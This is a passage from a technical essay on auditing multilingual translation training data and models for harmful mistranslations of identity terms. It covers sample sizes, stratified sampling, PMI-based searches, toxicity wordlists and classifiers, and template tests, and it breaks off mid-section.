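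In 15 of the 205 corpora, the volunteers found no correct lines. Seven of these were in CCAligned, seven in OSCAR and one in WikiMatrix. Kreutzer and colleagues also report that more than 10% of the lines were pornographic in 11 CCAligned languages, though their detailed results show only nine. Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya, had the highest share, at 24%.

Large languages are not always safe. In CCAligned, wrong translations become slightly more common when the average takes size into account, because some of the largest corpora are badly misaligned. Italian has 58 million pairs, and 60 of the 100 that a volunteer read were wrong. (With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.)

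These ratings correlate somewhat with how well a model translates. For 21 languages, the researchers compared them with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the size of the corpus and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good pairs.

The audit is much less informative about harm. Volunteers flagged almost nothing as offensive in the three parallel datasets, and nothing among the 1,997 WikiMatrix pairs. But even if those pairs had been a random sample of the whole dataset, zero in 1,997 would be compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or about 140,000 of its 95 million pairs. Volunteers also had instructions to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning came across, so they could mark a long, otherwise accurate pair as correct even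 if one side used a slur where the other used a group's neutral name. They might still flag the pair as offensive, but the flag did not record whether one side or both were offensive.

### Readers who don't know the language

When the researchers could not find a speaker of a language, volunteers used dictionaries, searched the web for the sentence, and looked at the page it came from. This took up to two hours per 100 lines, whereas a native speaker could get through 100 good English sentences in under two minutes.

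To test how well non-speakers could label lines, Kreutzer and colleagues had them relabel some that speakers had already labeled. On CCAligned, the non-speakers agreed with the speakers about whether a line was correct for 79% of lines, averaged over ten languages. Agreement fell to 66% when they chose among all six labels, which divided correct lines into three subtypes. The researchers call this strong evidence that good annotation doesn't require proficiency.

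High agreement with a speaker can overstate how well a non-speaker judges pairs. For Javanese, the non-speaker agreed with the speaker on 92% of lines, but only 5% of the lines were correct, so marking every line incorrect would have scored 95%. For Turkish, where 45% of lines were correct, the non-speaker scored 64%, against 55% for marking every line incorrect. For Spanish, the non-speaker scored 91%, far above the score for marking every line correct or every line incorrect. Non-speakers can recognise garbage but have more trouble judging whether fluent text matches.

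Some of the researchers' methods also work for a harm audit. Numbers that differ between the two sides reveal many bad pairs. The researchers also noticed that a word mistranslated once is often mistranslated many more times in the same corpus, which makes the error easy to spot. But a non-speaker has to suspect the word first, and a small bilingual dictionary may list the slur as an ordinary translation of the group's name, or not list it at all.

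### Labels that name the wrong language

Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language codes in the five datasets and in a sixth, JW300, which comes from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. They found 83 wrong or nonstandard codes. JW300 had 70 of them, including 48 for sign languages. Its "Zambian Sign Language" corpus paired English with copies of the same English, probably because the original pages contained videos with sign-language interpreters. OSCAR used the official code for Tosk Albanian to label text in Alemannic, the group of German dialects that includes Swiss German.

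A further 59 codes were ambiguous because one code covered another. For example, WikiMatrix has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, and readers can't tell from the Serbo-Croatian label which of the other three languages that corpus contains.

The practical danger for an auditor is hiring someone who reads the wrong language. An Albanian speaker can't judge Alemannic text, and a search for Albanian slurs won't find Alemannic ones. Reading ten lines before recruiting anyone would often prevent this.

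### Lighter reviews and newer ones

Google's MADLAD-400 project (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) took a quicker approach. It collected 4.1 billion sentence pairs from public sources, covering 156 languages, to train translation models. Reviewers read 20 pairs for each language. They looked for pornography and offensive content, checked that the languages seemed right, and judged whether the translations were plausible. Judging plausibility was mostly guesswork, since the team did not have native speakers for all the languages.

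A sample of 20 pairs will probably reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a rarer one. If 10% of a corpus is pornographic, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one such pair. At 1%, the chance drops to 18%. A similar review of the project's single-language text, at 20 documents per language, led Kudugunta and colleagues to drop 79 of 498 languages and uncovered five datasets labelled as the wrong language.

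More recent audits suggest that the problems found in 2021 persist, at least for small languages. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the 2021 method to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. They sampled 100 of the 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs listed in the public version of Meta's mined data and found one usable pair. Only 12% of the Lombard sample from HPLT 3.0, the European collection, was correct, mostly because the software had mistaken related languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese for Lombard.

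Two audits of the same dataset can also differ widely, as they did for Lombard. In samples of the WikiMatrix Lombard–English pairs, Kreutzer and colleagues rated 13% as correct, including boilerplate, while Signoroni and Rychlý rated 31% as correct on the same basis. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two teams may have judged differently, but they also seem to have used different releases, one with about 44,000 pairs and the other with about 10,000, so an auditor should record exactly which file the readers saw.

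Some new corpora are better. *MITRA* (2026) presents 1.7 million mined pairs in Sanskrit, Tibetan and Buddhist Chinese. In a check of 100 random pairs, 73 matched perfectly, 16 partly and 11 badly.

HPLT's developers read more of their corpus than most. For 23 languages, Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers inspect between 50 and 1,000 documents each, and they published the results as 95% confidence intervals, which more auditors should do. Between 66% and 75% of the "Bosnian" documents, for instance, were in another language, mostly Serbian. These documents were monolingual, however. To evaluate the 1.1 billion mined pairs, the researchers trained translation systems and reported automatic scores, which can stay high even when a model has learned a harmful match.

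Models can also do some of the reading. *UPRPRC* (2025), which describes a corpus of United Nations documents, used three language models to judge whether the texts matched. At the setting chosen for the final corpus, the estimated error rate was 1.0% with ChatGLM3, 1.9% with Qwen2 and 5.9% with GPT-4. People then labelled 100 paragraph pairs to check the models, but they used only the English side of the data, so they could not have found a slur in any other language. All three models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but a developer who has a model read a million pairs still needs people to check its answers on pairs that contain the terms in question.

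### The arithmetic of a rare slur

In an invented example, a corpus has one million pairs, 400 of which contain the name of a particular group. In 120 of those 400, the target side contains a slur although the source contains nothing offensive. Those 120 are 30% of the pairs containing the name, which may be enough for a model to learn the association, but only 0.012% of the corpus.

If a share p of the pairs has the fault and a reader draws n at random, the chance of seeing at least one is:

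P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a random sample of 100 pairs from the whole corpus, the chance of finding at least one such pair is 1 − 0.99988¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2%, so an audit like the one in 2021 would almost certainly miss the problem. For a 95% chance, the reader needs to check about 25,000 pairs. At the speeds that Kreutzer and colleagues reported, that would take between about 8 and 500 hours for one language pair, and the reader would probably find only a handful of examples, which they might not recognise as a pattern.

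If software first pulls out the 400 pairs that contain the name, and the reader then takes ten of those at random, the chance of seeing at least one slur is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance of seeing two or more, which is when most people would get suspicious, is about 85%, and it rises to over 99% with 20 pairs.

So the number of pairs to read depends on how common the error is in the group that the reader samples:

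| Share of pairs with the error | Pairs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.012% | about 25,000 |

Because a model's probabilities roughly follow the frequencies in its data, an error in 1% of a term's pairs is unlikely to become the model's preferred translation. An error in 10% or more is a serious concern, especially if the correct pairs use many different wordings. Reading about 30 pairs for each term in each language therefore seems a reasonable default.

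Random sampling fails when the error depends on context. If a common name has 20,000 pairs and 60 of them contain the slur, a random sample of 30 has only a 9% chance of including one. But if 50 of those 60 come from the 70 sentences that also contain the word "lazy", the slur is the usual translation in such sentences, much as it seems to have been at WeChat. Ten pairs drawn from those 70 would almost certainly include it. An auditor should therefore sample separately from sentences with hostile words, and perhaps from those about crime.

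### Dividing the sample by term, language and site

Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups, or strata, and draws from each one. A harm audit divides the corpus first by identity term and then by language pair. The software should look for the term on both sides of each mined pair, since developers can train on the pairs in either direction. If a term has fewer than 30 pairs, someone should read them all, also because a model can learn a harmful translation of a rare term from fewer bad pairs.

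The third division is by source website. One site's template can supply most of a term's pairs, so a random draw may contain little else, while a small site with a harmful template may not appear at all. Suppose one website supplied 100 of the 400 pairs in the invented corpus, including 90 of the 120 slurs. A reader who takes ten pairs from that site and ten from the rest can expect about nine slurs in the first batch and one in the second, which would indicate that the slurs are concentrated on that site.

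The combined batch would make the problem look worse than it is, because the bad site supplies half of the sample. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its size:

rate = Σ (N_h / N) · p_h

Here N_h is the number of pairs in stratum h, N is the total number of pairs, and p_h is the share of pairs in stratum h that the reader found to be bad. In the example, the weighted estimate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, which matches the true share, whereas the unweighted batch would give 0.50.

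If the provenance records are good enough, it can also help to divide the sample by the source and age of the crawl. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a review of an earlier HPLT release in which readers took 50 documents per language from each of four such groups. Unnatural text was about half as likely in the newer Common Crawl pages as in the other three groups. Alignment scores matter too, because a reader who looks only at the top-ranked pairs may overestimate the quality of the corpus. In *Quality Does Matter*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) ranked mined pairs and found large differences in quality between portions of the same corpus.

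Fifty terms in 20 language pairs make 1,000 strata, even before dividing by website, and reading 30 training pairs from each would mean reading 30,000. A first pass of ten per stratum is more realistic, with further reading in strata where problems appear. The plain random sample of 100 for each language is also worth keeping, because a list of identity terms never contains every name and spelling, and a term-based sample is poorly suited to finding broader problems, such as half the corpus being in the wrong language.

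### Choosing and protecting the readers

The reader has to know both languages well and know how people currently use the words in question. The reader's dialect also matters. The only annotator in the Lombard audit spoke an Eastern variety, while most of the valid text was in Western ones. For many languages, a developer will find only one reader, but one person's judgment can be a weak basis for an estimate. When two people read Czech documents for Oepen and colleagues, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%.

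People also find it hard to agree on what is offensive, especially with reclaimed words, which members of a group use among themselves but which remain insults from outsiders. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while building a dataset of English queer slang. Their sources described about 15% of the terms as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive. In a trial with 25 sentences, pairs of annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a sentence was harmful, but only 53% of the time on whether its author belonged to the group. After they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, agreement rose to 88% and 75%.

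The researchers then asked 33 volunteers to label 20 sentences each. The volunteers' agreement with the main annotator was 0.66 on harm and 0.22 on the author's identity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Someone reading mined pairs will often be no better able than these volunteers to tell who is speaking.

Narrower questions should help. A reader can say whether the source word is offensive in this sentence, whether the target word is, and whether the source's author would plausibly accept the translation, or answer "can't tell" to any of these. Translations can be hard to judge because a word that a group has reclaimed in English may have only an insulting equivalent in the other language. If two competent readers disagree about such a pair, the auditor should keep both answers. Veloso and colleagues put 121 sentences that seemed to come from group members, but might be harmful,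 into a restricted set available on request.

The work can also be unpleasant. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a translation evaluation whose organisers paid annotators a standard commercial translator's wage and screened the text for disturbing content. A harm auditor can pay the same wage but can't screen out the disturbing pairs, because someone has to read them. Software can at least remove obvious pornography first, which would spare the reader a quarter of the lines in a corpus like CCAligned's Oromo. Readers should know in advance what they will see, and be free to skip a term or stop.

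Members of the insulted group are often the best judges of whether a word is insulting, and the most likely to be hurt by reading it. If ten pairs already show that a name is paired with a slur, auditors don't need to ask them to read the other 390.

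## Searching the whole corpus for repeated harmful matches

A million pairs are too many for anyone to read, but software can search them all and count how often each word appears opposite the name of a group. Even a harmful correspondence that affects only a few hundred pairs should show up as an unusually high count.

### How the search works

1. Speakers of each language list its identity terms, including plurals, other inflected forms and common spellings.
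2. They also list its toxic words, especially slurs for the groups on the first list.
3. Alignment software links each word in a pair to the word that corresponds to it on the other side.
4. For each identity term, the software counts how many pairs match it with each target word, and compares that with how common the word is in the whole corpus.
5. The software ranks the results, and speakers read some of the pairs behind the top ones.

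An English list of identity terms could start from HolisticBias, the source of the test sentences that Costa-jussà and colleagues translated in 2022. It has nearly 600 descriptors in 13 categories, including ability, race and sexual orientation. The descriptors reflect contemporary American English, so speakers of other languages need to add terms for the groups that people insult where they live.

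The software should count every target word, including words that are not on the toxic list, so that it can also catch matches such as "Palestinian" with "terrorist". The search has to run in both directions.

Alignment matters because a toxic word in the same pair as an identity term may translate something else. When Costa-jussà and colleagues aligned the toxic translations of their test sentences, 75.6% of the toxic words corresponded to the identity descriptor, 17.4% to the surrounding sentence, and 7.0% to a noun such as "parent". These were a model's translations rather than training pairs, and the shares varied greatly between languages. Still, they suggest that counting words that appear in the same pair, without aligning them, would often attribute a toxic word to the wrong source word.

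That cruder count is also worth keeping, because the aligner may leave a slur unlinked or attach it to the wrong word if the source sentence has no counterpart for it.

### A worked example

In the invented corpus of one million pairs, 120 of the 400 pairs that contain the group's name have a slur on the target side and nothing offensive on the source side. If the same mismatch occurs in 200 of the other 999,600 pairs, its rate is 30% among pairs with the name and 0.02% among the rest.

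Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this as a single number. For a term t and a slur s:

PMI(t, s) = log₂ [ P(t, s) / (P(t) · P(s)) ]

P(t) is the share of all pairs that contain the term (400 in a million), P(s) is the share with an unmatched slur (320 in a million), and P(t, s) is the share with both (120 in a million). If the term and the slur were unrelated, about 0.13 pairs would contain both. The actual count is 120, which is 937.5 times as many. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 9.9 bits. A PMI of 0 means that two things occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio.

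The slur would not be at the top of the ranking, as some more invented counts show:

| Target word | Pairs with the name | Pairs in the whole corpus | Share of the name's pairs | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled surname | 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 11.3 |
| The correct translation of the name | 250 | 300 | 62.5% | 11.0 |
| The slur, unmatched | 120 | 320 | 30% | 9.9 |
| "Village" | 40 | 5,000 | 10% | 4.3 |
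| "The" | 360 | 900,000 | 90% | 0.0 |

The misspelled surname ranks first because PMI exaggerates rare coincidences. Ignoring words that appear with the term in fewer than, say, five pairs removes most such results. The correct translation should rank high for nearly every term, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the alignment or the data. The share column is a better guide than PMI to what a model will learn.

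Another 30 of the 400 pairs have a slur on both sides. Speakers should check whether each pair is a faithful translation, because the source might contain a general swear word where the target has an ethnic slur, or the two slurs might refer to different groups. The faithful pairs are worth keeping, and the rest belong with the 120.

Like random sampling, a search on single terms can miss an error that depends on context. For example, the common name with 20,000 pairs has a slur in 60 of them, and 50 of those 60 are among the 70 pairs that also contain "lazy". If the slur occurs in 200 other pairs, its PMI with the name alone is only 3.5 bits, so the match may fall far down the list, but its PMI with the name and "lazy" together is 11.4 bits. The software should therefore repeat the count for each term combined with words that often occur near it. This produces many more results to check,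 so it makes sense to start with negative adjectives.

### Matched and unmatched toxicity

The most widely used toxic wordlists come from *No Language Left Behind*, which provides one for each of 200 languages. Professional translators worked from an English list, with instructions that included each entry's part of speech, register and dictionary definition. They could add around forty items with no English equivalent. The median list has 143 entries, the shortest 36 and the longest 6,078. Languages with many inflected forms tend to have long lists. For example, the Czech list has 2,534 entries.

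The detectors built on these lists search for entries that appear as separate words, and can require at least one or at least two different entries. They also distinguish unmatched toxicity, where only one side of a pair contains a listed item, from matched toxicity, where both sides do. Matched toxicity doesn't show that one item translates the other.

Meta's researchers tested the detectors on English internet comments people had labelled as toxic or harmless. About 14% were toxic. No comparable data existed for most other languages, so the researchers translated the comments with their own system. The averages below cover the languages the system translated reasonably well, with a score above 45 on a variant of chrF. Recall is the share of toxic comments the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were toxic.

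| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, at least one item | 66.8 | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| English, at least two items | 32.3 | 19.7 | 88.1 |
| French, at least one item | 61.6 | 63.6 | 59.6 |
| Average, at least one item | 29.0 | 22.8 | 56.0 |
| Average, at least one item on each side | 27.8 | 20.0 | 69.5 |
| Average, at least two items | 5.8 | 3.2 | 76.0 |
| Coin flip | 22.2 | 51.4 | 14.1 |

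The detector finds 71% of toxic comments in English but only 22.8% in the average language. Some of the toxicity may have been lost in translation, so the detector's lists could be better than the lower figure suggests. The test can't distinguish toxicity lost in translation from toxicity the lists missed.

The one-item rule is better for an audit because people check the results and can discard false alarms. Automatically removing pairs with a toxicity imbalance requires higher precision.

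Without the comparison between terms, false alarms would still far outnumber the unmatched slurs. The one-item detector flagged an average of 2.6% of the harmless comments. At that rate, it would flag about 26,000 harmless pairs in the invented corpus, which has only 320 unmatched slurs. But it would flag only about seven of the 280 pairs that contain the group's name and no unmatched slur.

Low recall does little damage to the ranking if the detector misses slurs at the same rate throughout the corpus. If it finds a quarter of them, it will count 30 slurs in the 400 pairs and 50 in the rest of the corpus. The apparent share of slurs in the 400 pairs drops from 30% to 7.5%, but the PMI stays at 9.9 bits because their apparent share of the whole corpus also falls by a factor of four. Real lists miss slurs unevenly, though. The detector never counts a slur that isn't on its list, which is another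 reason to count all target words.

### Toxicity in Meta's training data

Meta's researchers also ran the unmatched detector on their own training pairs. Since the lists differ in length and quality, they used the Bible as a baseline. It exists in many languages and should be about equally toxic in all of them, so they subtracted the rate for each language's Bible from the rates for its other corpora. (Where they had no Bible, they left the rates uncorrected.)

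Possible toxicity varied a lot between languages and corpora. In several languages, it was more common in OpenSubtitles, a corpus of film and television subtitles, and in the QED corpus than in the mined data. This is a little reassuring about mined pairs in general, but a corpus with a low average could still have a slur in 30% of the pairs containing a particular name.

Reading some of the flagged pairs was more useful and showed that a large proportion were misaligned. Usually the toxic content was missing from the other side, and less often the other side had a much milder version. *No Language Left Behind* gives no exact proportion.

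An auditor who finds a mismatched slur should first check whether the rest of the sentence pair matches. If the two sentences are about different things, the mismatch is a mining error, and other pairs from the same source or with similar alignment scores probably have the same fault. If everything matches except the slur, the more likely cause is a translator, a template or a translation system. It helps to count the two kinds of error separately.

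### Where wordlists fail

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers read every translation that the wordlist detector had flagged in eight languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. For Catalan, Spanish, French and Basque, fewer than 1% of the flags were false. For Western Persian, 427 of 1,192 were false (35.8%), and for Simplified Chinese, 29 of 49 (59.2%). In these false flags, the listed words were harmless in context.

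These figures are probably too optimistic for a mined corpus, because the test sentences were about people's identities and led the model to produce many real insults. On more formal text, false alarms were much more common, and the speakers confirmed only four toxic items in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages.

Many insults are also ordinary words, such as the names of animals, and terms for body parts appear in biology articles. Because the detectors convert everything to lower case, they can't distinguish a man's name from a vulgar noun with the same spelling. It helps to replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase that is nearly always toxic, but the phrase will miss other toxic uses of the word. Costa-jussà and colleagues left out Igbo and Pangasinan because the lists for those languages had so many ambiguous entries.

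Inflection causes the opposite error: toxic words are missed when a list lacks some of their forms. The speakers also read up to 280 unflagged translations per language, looking for these missing forms. They found them in 2.9% of the French sample, 2.5% of the Basque sample, and few or no translations in the other languages. The samples came from the types of sentence most likely to produce toxicity. However, the speakers were told to ignore offensive words that were not on the list in any form, so these low rates don't measure how complete the lists are.

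Words are hard to find in some scripts. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, and simple software splits words incorrectly in several other scripts. Costa-jussà and colleagues dropped 27 languages for this reason, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai. Hindi, Kannada and Telugu also had some of the worst results in the test on translated comments. An auditor can use a word splitter made for the language, or search for the character sequence and accept more false alarms.

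The hardest problem is that most of the lists began as translations from American English. Some entries have no equivalent in the other language, and a translator who feels obliged to supply one may invent a phrase that nobody uses. Translators can also easily leave out insults that exist only in the other language. *No Language Left Behind* says racial and ethnic slurs are perhaps the hardest terms to translate. Smaller languages often have few translators to catch each other's omissions.

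A list translated from English may cover swearing fairly well and still lack the local slur for a neighbouring minority, which is a serious gap for a harm audit. Speakers of the language can fill it by writing down, for each identity term, the neutral name, the offensive names and any word that is offensive only in some contexts. Adding ten well-chosen slurs with all their inflected forms may help the audit more than adding another hundred profanities.

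### What OmniTOX improves

Trained classifiers avoid some of these problems by scoring a whole sentence. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected spoken sentences in 30 languages, had people label them as toxic or not, and trained a classifier on them. On transcripts of the recordings, the classifier had an average F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the ETOX wordlists. ETOX found over 80% of the profanities but had more trouble with hate speech and threats. But at the setting used for this comparison, only about 30% of the sentences the classifier flagged were toxic.

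The two detectors' scores had a correlation of only 0.12 on transcripts, so they seem to catch largely different things. An auditor with the resources to check the results should run both.

Alastruey and colleagues introduced OmniTOX, the successor to MuTox, in 2026. It feeds a sentence's OmniSONAR vector into a small network that estimates how likely the sentence is to be toxic. The researchers measured it by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. OmniTOX averaged 0.860 over 30 languages, compared with 0.798 for MuTox, and did better than MuTox in 28 of them.

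Most of the improvement came from the better encoder. With MuTox's original classifier design and OmniSONAR vectors, the average was already 0.854. A version trained only on English and Spanish scored 0.821, which suggests that the classifier can recognise toxicity in languages it has no labelled examples for.

OmniTOX accepts more than 1,600 languages, but the researchers could test only these 30. Scores for individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972, but they are rough because no language except English and Spanish had more than 245 test sentences. The researchers compared OmniTOX with MuTox, not directly with wordlists. OmniTOX doesn't need to split sentences into words or list every inflection, and it can take context into account, but nobody has measured how much each of these helps.

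A high score on one side of a pair doesn't show that the pair is wrong, so Alastruey and colleagues compare the two sides. Let z be the classifier's raw score for a sentence, before conversion to a probability, and μ the average raw score of known harmless sentences in that language. Subtracting μ corrects for a classifier that is harsher on some languages than on others:

Δ = (z_target − μ_target) − (z_source − μ_source)

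A translation is flagged if Δ is above a threshold and the target's probability of being toxic is above 20%. The Δ threshold is set so that about 5% of harmless pairs exceed it.

In an invented example, a source sentence has a raw score of −3.0 in a language with an average of −4.0. Its translation has a raw score of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%, in a language with an average of −2.5. Subtracting each language's average gives corrected scores of 1.0 and 3.0, so Δ is 2.0. The translation is flagged because Δ is above the threshold of 1.5.

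Alastruey and colleagues used this formula to test their systems' translations, but it works just as well on training pairs. In the invented corpus, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could wrongly flag up to 50,000 pairs, compared with 14 of the 280 pairs that have the name but no unmatched slur. So, as with wordlists, the useful figure is how much more often the detector flags pairs containing a term than other pairs.

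OmniTOX can't replace the wordlists entirely, because it doesn't identify the toxic word or the kind of toxicity. It may also score some identity terms as slightly toxic in themselves. *No Language Left Behind* cites research showing that classifiers wrongly associate the language of underrepresented groups with toxicity. Comparing the two sides should cancel part of that bias, but only if the classifier has the same bias in both languages.

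### Concepts that occur together in instruction data

Word alignment doesn't work for instruction data, because an answer isn't a translation of its question. The software can instead count which words appear in the answers when the instruction contains an identity term. These counts would quickly reveal biographies of disabled people that keep beginning with "despite", but they would probably miss contempt that is worded differently each time.

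*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts concepts instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs or an academic tone. The researchers ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features became active at any point in the text. Another model had written short labels for most of the features by comparing texts that activated each feature with texts that didn't.

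For every two features i and j, they then calculated a normalized version of PMI:

NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) / −log₂ P(i, j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 when two features always occur together and 0 when they are unrelated. The slur in the million-pair example would score 0.76. Many high-scoring feature pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only those whose labels had dissimilar meanings. In their analysis of real datasets, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

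The researchers first tested whether the method could find patterns they had planted. They mixed ten unusual texts into 990 ordinary ones, for example Croatian texts full of emojis or explanations of baseball rules in slang. The method found each pattern. A language model searching the same texts for correlations found the patterns only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In a larger test, 0.5% of 10,000 texts were slangy baseball explanations, and the language model found the pattern in four of ten batches. The researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

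In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language appeared alongside features for race, gender and religion. This pattern reflects how people write comments and could teach a model to associate racial, gender and religious groups with abuse. A separate model checked the texts and confirmed most of these associations.

The result most relevant to an audit came from the instruction data behind Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appeared in many answers to mathematics problems because the model that generated them had been instructed to include it. Tulu 3 learned to use the sentence too, most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even did so in some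 programming questions, while a comparable Llama model never did.

One line in a generation prompt produced a repeated phrase, which the model then applied to questions outside mathematics. The language model the researchers used for comparison did not find this pattern. The phrase is harmless, but a stereotype could enter a model the same way.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 instructions ask for a biography of a disabled person. If a feature for overcoming hardship is active in 80 of those answers and in 200 of the other 9,900, the NPMI is 0.69, which passes the 0.6 cutoff. But the similarity filter might still remove the pair, because "disability" and "overcoming hardship" may count as related labels due to how often people write about them together. The filter helps find surprising patterns but could hide familiar stereotypes, so an auditor should probably switch it off for identity terms and accept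 having more results to read.

Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of this autoencoder's features, and suggest that some are missing because Goodfire, the interpretability company that released it, had removed many harmful ones. A search for slurs needs those harmful features. An auditor could use a different autoencoder, or add the results of a wordlist or OmniTOX to the table as one more feature. The number of combinations is also a problem, since 61,521 features make about 1.9 billion pairs, but looking only at features related to identity greatly reduces it.

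Preference data calls for another comparison, because each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, and training favors whatever distinguishes them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents a way to predict from such data which behaviors reinforcement learning will strengthen, and to find the examples responsible, before training begins. Ai2, which also published the rebuilt Meta data, reports that Goodfire used Ai2's open training data to trace a decline in a model's safety to individual preference examples. An auditor can similarly check whether the preferred answers about one group contain more contempt than the rejected ones, even if neither set looks alarming when read alone.

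## Testing the trained model and tracing errors to their data

A high count of bad pairs suggests that a model will make an error, but the developer still has to check whether the error occurs. The usual check is a template test, in which testers put each identity term into many harmless sentences, translate them with the model, and count how often the same wrong word appears in the output. If a wrong word recurs, they can search the training data for the pairs that caused it.

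### What 472,991 test sentences found

The HolisticBias dataset builds English sentences by combining descriptors, such as "disabled", with 30 nouns, such as "parent", and templates, such as "I am a [noun phrase]". Each descriptor appears in about 780 sentences on average. In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues translated all 472,991 sentences into 164 languages with Meta's 200-language system and ran a wordlist toxicity detector on the translations. The detector had flagged none of the English sentences, so they counted any listed word in a translation as added toxicity.

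Depending on the language, 0% to 5% of the translations were toxic. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers had removed languages with higher rates, which they attributed to faulty wordlists. Only 13 languages reached 1%, and six exceeded 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. A language's toxicity rate had almost no correlation with its translation quality (−0.06), so languages with good quality scores should be tested too.

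Nonsense words such as "doff" had the highest rate, at 3.0%. Among real identity categories, the rate was highest for sexual orientation (1.5%), followed by gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%).

Averages like these can hide an error that keeps returning. For four of the languages in which native speakers checked the flagged translations, the researchers also report how often "queer" had a toxic translation:

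| Language | Flagged translations | Flags that were harmless in context | Toxic translations of "queer", out of about 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% | 374 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% | 201 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% | not reported |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% | not reported |
| French | 898 | 0.1% | 218 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0% | 24 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% | not reported |

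In French, the detector flagged only 0.2% of all translations, but about 28% of sentences containing "queer" came out toxic. Testers should therefore report a rate for each term. They also can't compare raw rates between languages, because the detector's false alarm rate varies by language.

In 75.6% of the toxic sentences, the toxic word corresponded to the descriptor. In Yoruba and Luo, however, most toxic words translated part of the template instead, nearly always "worst" in "I think [plural noun phrase] are the worst". These two languages have two of the six highest rates, but their rates mainly reflect how the system translates "worst" or how the wordlist treats the translation.

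Templates that expressed love or hate led to toxic translations much more often than the others. This fits WeChat's error, which also depended on the rest of the sentence. But HolisticBias would probably not have caught Instagram's error, because its sentences imitate a conversation between two people, and the researchers say it can't measure added toxicity in biographical text. HolisticBias also tests translation only from English. An auditor can fill such gaps with a small test, since putting 50 terms into 60 new sentences each makes only 3,000 translations per language.

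### Newer tests and systems

Some HolisticBias descriptors, such as "trailer trash", are insulting in English, so a correct translation may contain a word from the toxicity wordlists. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) therefore added human translations for comparison. Linguists translated the templates, nouns and descriptors separately into seven languages, and software combined the parts into about 6 million sentences. The wordlist check counted a machine translation as toxic only if it contained more offensive words than both the source and the human translation.

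By this stricter standard, Meta's 2022 system still added toxicity to as many as 1.7% of translations, depending on the language and direction. With the MuTox classifier, the highest rate was 2.3%. Descriptors of ability caused the most added toxicity in translations from English, and descriptors of body type caused the most in translations into English. (The paper gives the model's size as 3 billion parameters but links to the 600-million-parameter version.)

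Results for newer systems look much better, although they come from an easier test. Alastruey and colleagues used the OmniTOX classifier to compare their two 2026 systems with Meta's 2022 system and Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose language model, across 207 languages. The classifier flagged 0.04% to 0.07% of translations from English. For translations into English, it flagged 0.25% for Gemma, 0.52% and 0.69% for the new Meta systems, and 1.10% for the old one.

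The test sentences came from BOUQuET, a collection of professionally written, non-toxic text. The researchers warn that these sentences may not trigger added toxicity and suggest using a set like Tan and colleagues' in future. Even the 2022 system, which had translated "queer" badly, had an added toxicity rate of just 0.07% when translating BOUQuET from English. The low rates therefore give little assurance about identity terms.

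Developers can run the harder test themselves with *MT-LENS* (García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues, 2024), an open toolkit that translates HolisticBias with a chosen model and checks the results with ETOX, MuTox and a third detector, Detoxify. The toolkit first removes English sentences that MuTox classifies as toxic. It then applies quality estimation to the flagged translations, because a very unfaithful translation may be a hallucination.

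### Telling a learned mistranslation from a hallucination

An auditor who finds a slur in a translation needs to know whether searching the training data is likely to explain it. Costa-jussà and colleagues investigated this with two measurements.

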